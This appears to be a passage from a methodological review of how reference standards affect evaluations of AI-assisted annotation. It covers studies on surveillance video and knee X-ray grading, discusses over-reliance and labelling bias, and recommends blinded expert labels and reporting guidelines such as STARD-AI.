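Dreizin and colleagues propose using edited AI labels as a standard only if editing saves time, a blinded expert grades the edited labels above human ones, and that expert has difficulty telling AI labels from human labels. Only the blinded grading helps show whether the labels are correct. Saving time is the reason for using AI, and an expert may be unable to tell the two apart because both are good or because the model's mistakes look natural. In their test, the expert guessed wrong on 12 of 18 scans. The grading can also miss errors, because a single expert looking at the same scan may find the same wrong outline convincing. Dreizin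 and colleagues say that their results may not apply to other tasks or teams.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), eighteen volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos, with AI proposals for half of their videos. With the proposals, agreement between pairs of volunteers rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while agreement with a human consensus hardly changed (0.63 without and 0.64 with). The volunteers also worked about 23% faster with the proposals. They never deleted a proposal, but they left only 24% of them untouched and changed the label on half.

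The most visible change was that volunteers who saw proposals agreed more closely on when an event started and ended. Their choice of labels varied about as much as before. This looks like the harmless kind of standardisation, similar to removing the effect of brush size. However, the consensus is a poor standard for judging the annotations, because Gutiérrez and colleagues built it from all six annotations of each video, including those made with AI. Each person's work was therefore part of the standard used to judge it, and any shared shift towards the AI's proposals would have shifted the consensus too.

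### Knee X-rays scored against two standards

Whether AI assistance appears to work also depends on the reference standard. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same answers against two standards in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with AI and once without, in random order and 28 days apart. With AI, the students first gave their own answer, then saw the model's prediction, its confidence and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and could change their answer. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the model's predictions matched the original labels on 35 of the 50.

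Those labels came from a public repository, and the researchers had trained the model on other X-rays from the same source. The students' answers matched the labels 60.4% of the time without AI and 65.3% of the time with it, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.002).

The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the X-rays without seeing the original labels, the model's predictions or the students' answers. The usual scale runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 means doubtful. After discussion, the panel put 23 of the 50 knees in grade 1. The repository had listed 14 of these as healthy and 9 as diseased. On the 27 knees that the panel could classify, the students were right 78.4% of the time without AI and 80.8% with it, not a significant difference (p = 0.178).

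The paper's further analyses complicate the conclusion that better labels had exposed a false benefit. An odds ratio above 1 means the students were right more often with AI.

| Labels used for scoring | X-rays | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository | 27 clear knees | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel | 27 clear knees | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Repository | 23 doubtful knees | 1.37 | <0.001 |
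| Panel, doubtful knees counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The two standards give nearly the same result on the 27 clear knees. The benefit was no longer significant on these knees mainly because most of it had occurred on the 23 doubtful knees, which the researchers had dropped. On the doubtful knees, seeing the AI's output moved students to the repository's answer 116 times and away from it 26 times. This was an improvement only if the repository was right about knees that the panel could not classify. The benefit also shrank when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 X-rays and treated the doubtful ones as all healthy or all diseased, so the choice of labels mattered for those cases.

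The model might have learned the repository's way of settling borderline knees and passed it on to the students. Baltay and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. On the 28 X-rays where the panel disagreed with the repository, the model agreed with the repository 61% of the time, compared with 82% on the others.

The benefit may still be real. Of the 27 clear knees, 21 were diseased, so a student who answered "diseased" every time would have scored 77.8%. Averaging the accuracy on diseased knees with the accuracy on healthy knees avoids this problem, and by that measure the students improved from 76.4% to 81.0%. That gain is nearly as large as the one measured against the repository's labels, though it depends heavily on the six healthy knees. A secondary test comparing each student's two scores was also significant (p = 0.037).

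Baltay and colleagues accept that neither the panel's grades nor the repository's are known to be closer to the truth. The panel was independent of the AI, which removes one source of bias, but its grades were not reliable. Before discussion, its three members had a kappa of only 0.181 on the full scale and 0.381 on the yes-or-no question. Discussion sometimes led them to different final grades for X-rays that had received the same three initial grades. Their grades were also higher on average than the repository's, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for seeing disease.

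Measures of over-reliance, calculated from the same student answers, were just as sensitive to the reference standard. Under the repository's labels, students accepted a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of cases. Dropping the doubtful knees reduced this to 11.4%, and using the panel's labels for the rest reduced it to 7.8%. The kind of error students accepted also depended on how the doubtful knees were scored. Every accepted error was a missed case of disease when these knees were left out or counted as diseased, but 70% were false alarms when they were counted as healthy.

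The experiment can't show what the heatmap contributed, because no one saw the AI's answer without it. Students with no medical training are also a poor guide to how radiologists would respond. The scoring problem still applies when the participants are clinicians. Jin and colleagues, for example, came to doubt the label behind one of the three "errors" their AI had made on brain scans. An experimenter who plants errors relies on the same kind of label to decide which answers count as wrong.

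### What a defensible standard requires

The first step is to decide what the labels should represent. The dental review accepts expert reading of the same X-ray as an adequate standard when the developer claims only that a model finds dark areas, but the same labels are inadequate if the developer claims that it detects disease. For retinal photographs, experts can reasonably label "small red lesion" but need another test to label "microaneurysm". A heatmap is not an adequate standard in either case, because it shows what influenced the model.

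The people who make the labels should work without seeing the output of the model under test or of any closely related model. This matters most for test cases. Using AI drafts for training labels may make a model somewhat worse, but only a test with independently made labels will reveal that. Hiding the model's name is not enough, because an outline influences the expert regardless of who or what drew it.

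Complete blinding can cause errors when the test contains information that experts need. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial of bowel scans, describes this problem. No single test settles the diagnosis, so the researchers planned to use a panel of experts. Showing the panel the scans under study would inflate the scans' measured accuracy, but hiding them might lead the panel to the wrong diagnosis. The panel could decide without the scans, then see them and decide again. The METRIC researchers judged this impractical for a large trial, but it suits AI labelling because software can record the expert's first label before showing the model's. Researchers can then score the model against the first labels and use the second ones to find lesions that the experts overlooked.

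A project that can't label everything by hand can have experts label a random sample without AI. The sample has to be large enough to reveal a worrying difference. If a model matches about 92% of labels, a sample of 200 cases estimates that figure to within about four percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about two. The sample should include plenty of difficult cases, because experts will label easy ones the same way with or without an AI draft. Ideally, the project would randomly assign some experts to label the sample with the draft and others without it, so that neither memory nor a change of staff could explain the result.

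Evidence from outside the image, such as the biopsies and years of follow-up that Taib and colleagues used in their study of missed cancers, is better still. But AI can influence this evidence too. If the software's alarms decide which women have a biopsy, the cancers it misses are less likely to be found, and it will appear to miss fewer than it does. Follow-up of the women without alarms reduces this problem if it is long and complete enough. Combining kinds of evidence also needs care. Catalog of Bias cites an assessment in which studies that used two or more reference standards reported odds ratios 60% higher, on average, than studies that used one.

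For many findings, no biopsy or follow-up will show which label is correct. Researchers should then keep each expert's original label alongside the consensus and allow "indeterminate" as an answer. If Baltay and colleagues had published only the panel's final grades, no one could have seen how weak the agreement behind them was. Identifying the doubtful cases also lets others repeat the analysis with those cases left out, counted as healthy or counted as diseased. If the conclusion changes, the dispute is about the definition of the disease, and more data from the same panel won't resolve it. The shared errors discussed in the previous section are another reason to keep the individual labels, since the consensus alone doesn't show whether the experts agreed independently.

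Reporting guidelines already cover much of this. In *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023) recommend the QUADAS-2 checklist for judging studies of diagnostic tests, and the reference standard is one of its four areas. STARD 2015, the general guideline for reporting such studies, has 30 items. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, these include which reference standard the researchers used, how they applied it and whether the people reading the tests were blinded. STARD-AI is its extension for AI. The STARD-AI protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, extends the scope to image segmentation studies, which would include outlines like those of the retinal lesions.

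For experiments on AI assistance, Baltay and colleagues also want researchers to report how well the labellers agreed, in which direction the labels may be wrong and what happened to ambiguous cases. They would report over-reliance that leads to missed disease separately from over-reliance that leads to false alarms. When labels began as AI drafts, readers also need to know which model made the drafts, what data its developers trained it on and how many of its proposals the experts changed, all of which are easy to record. With this information, readers could have seen that the retinal outlines agreed so well because the doctors had left 444 of them exactly as the model drew them.
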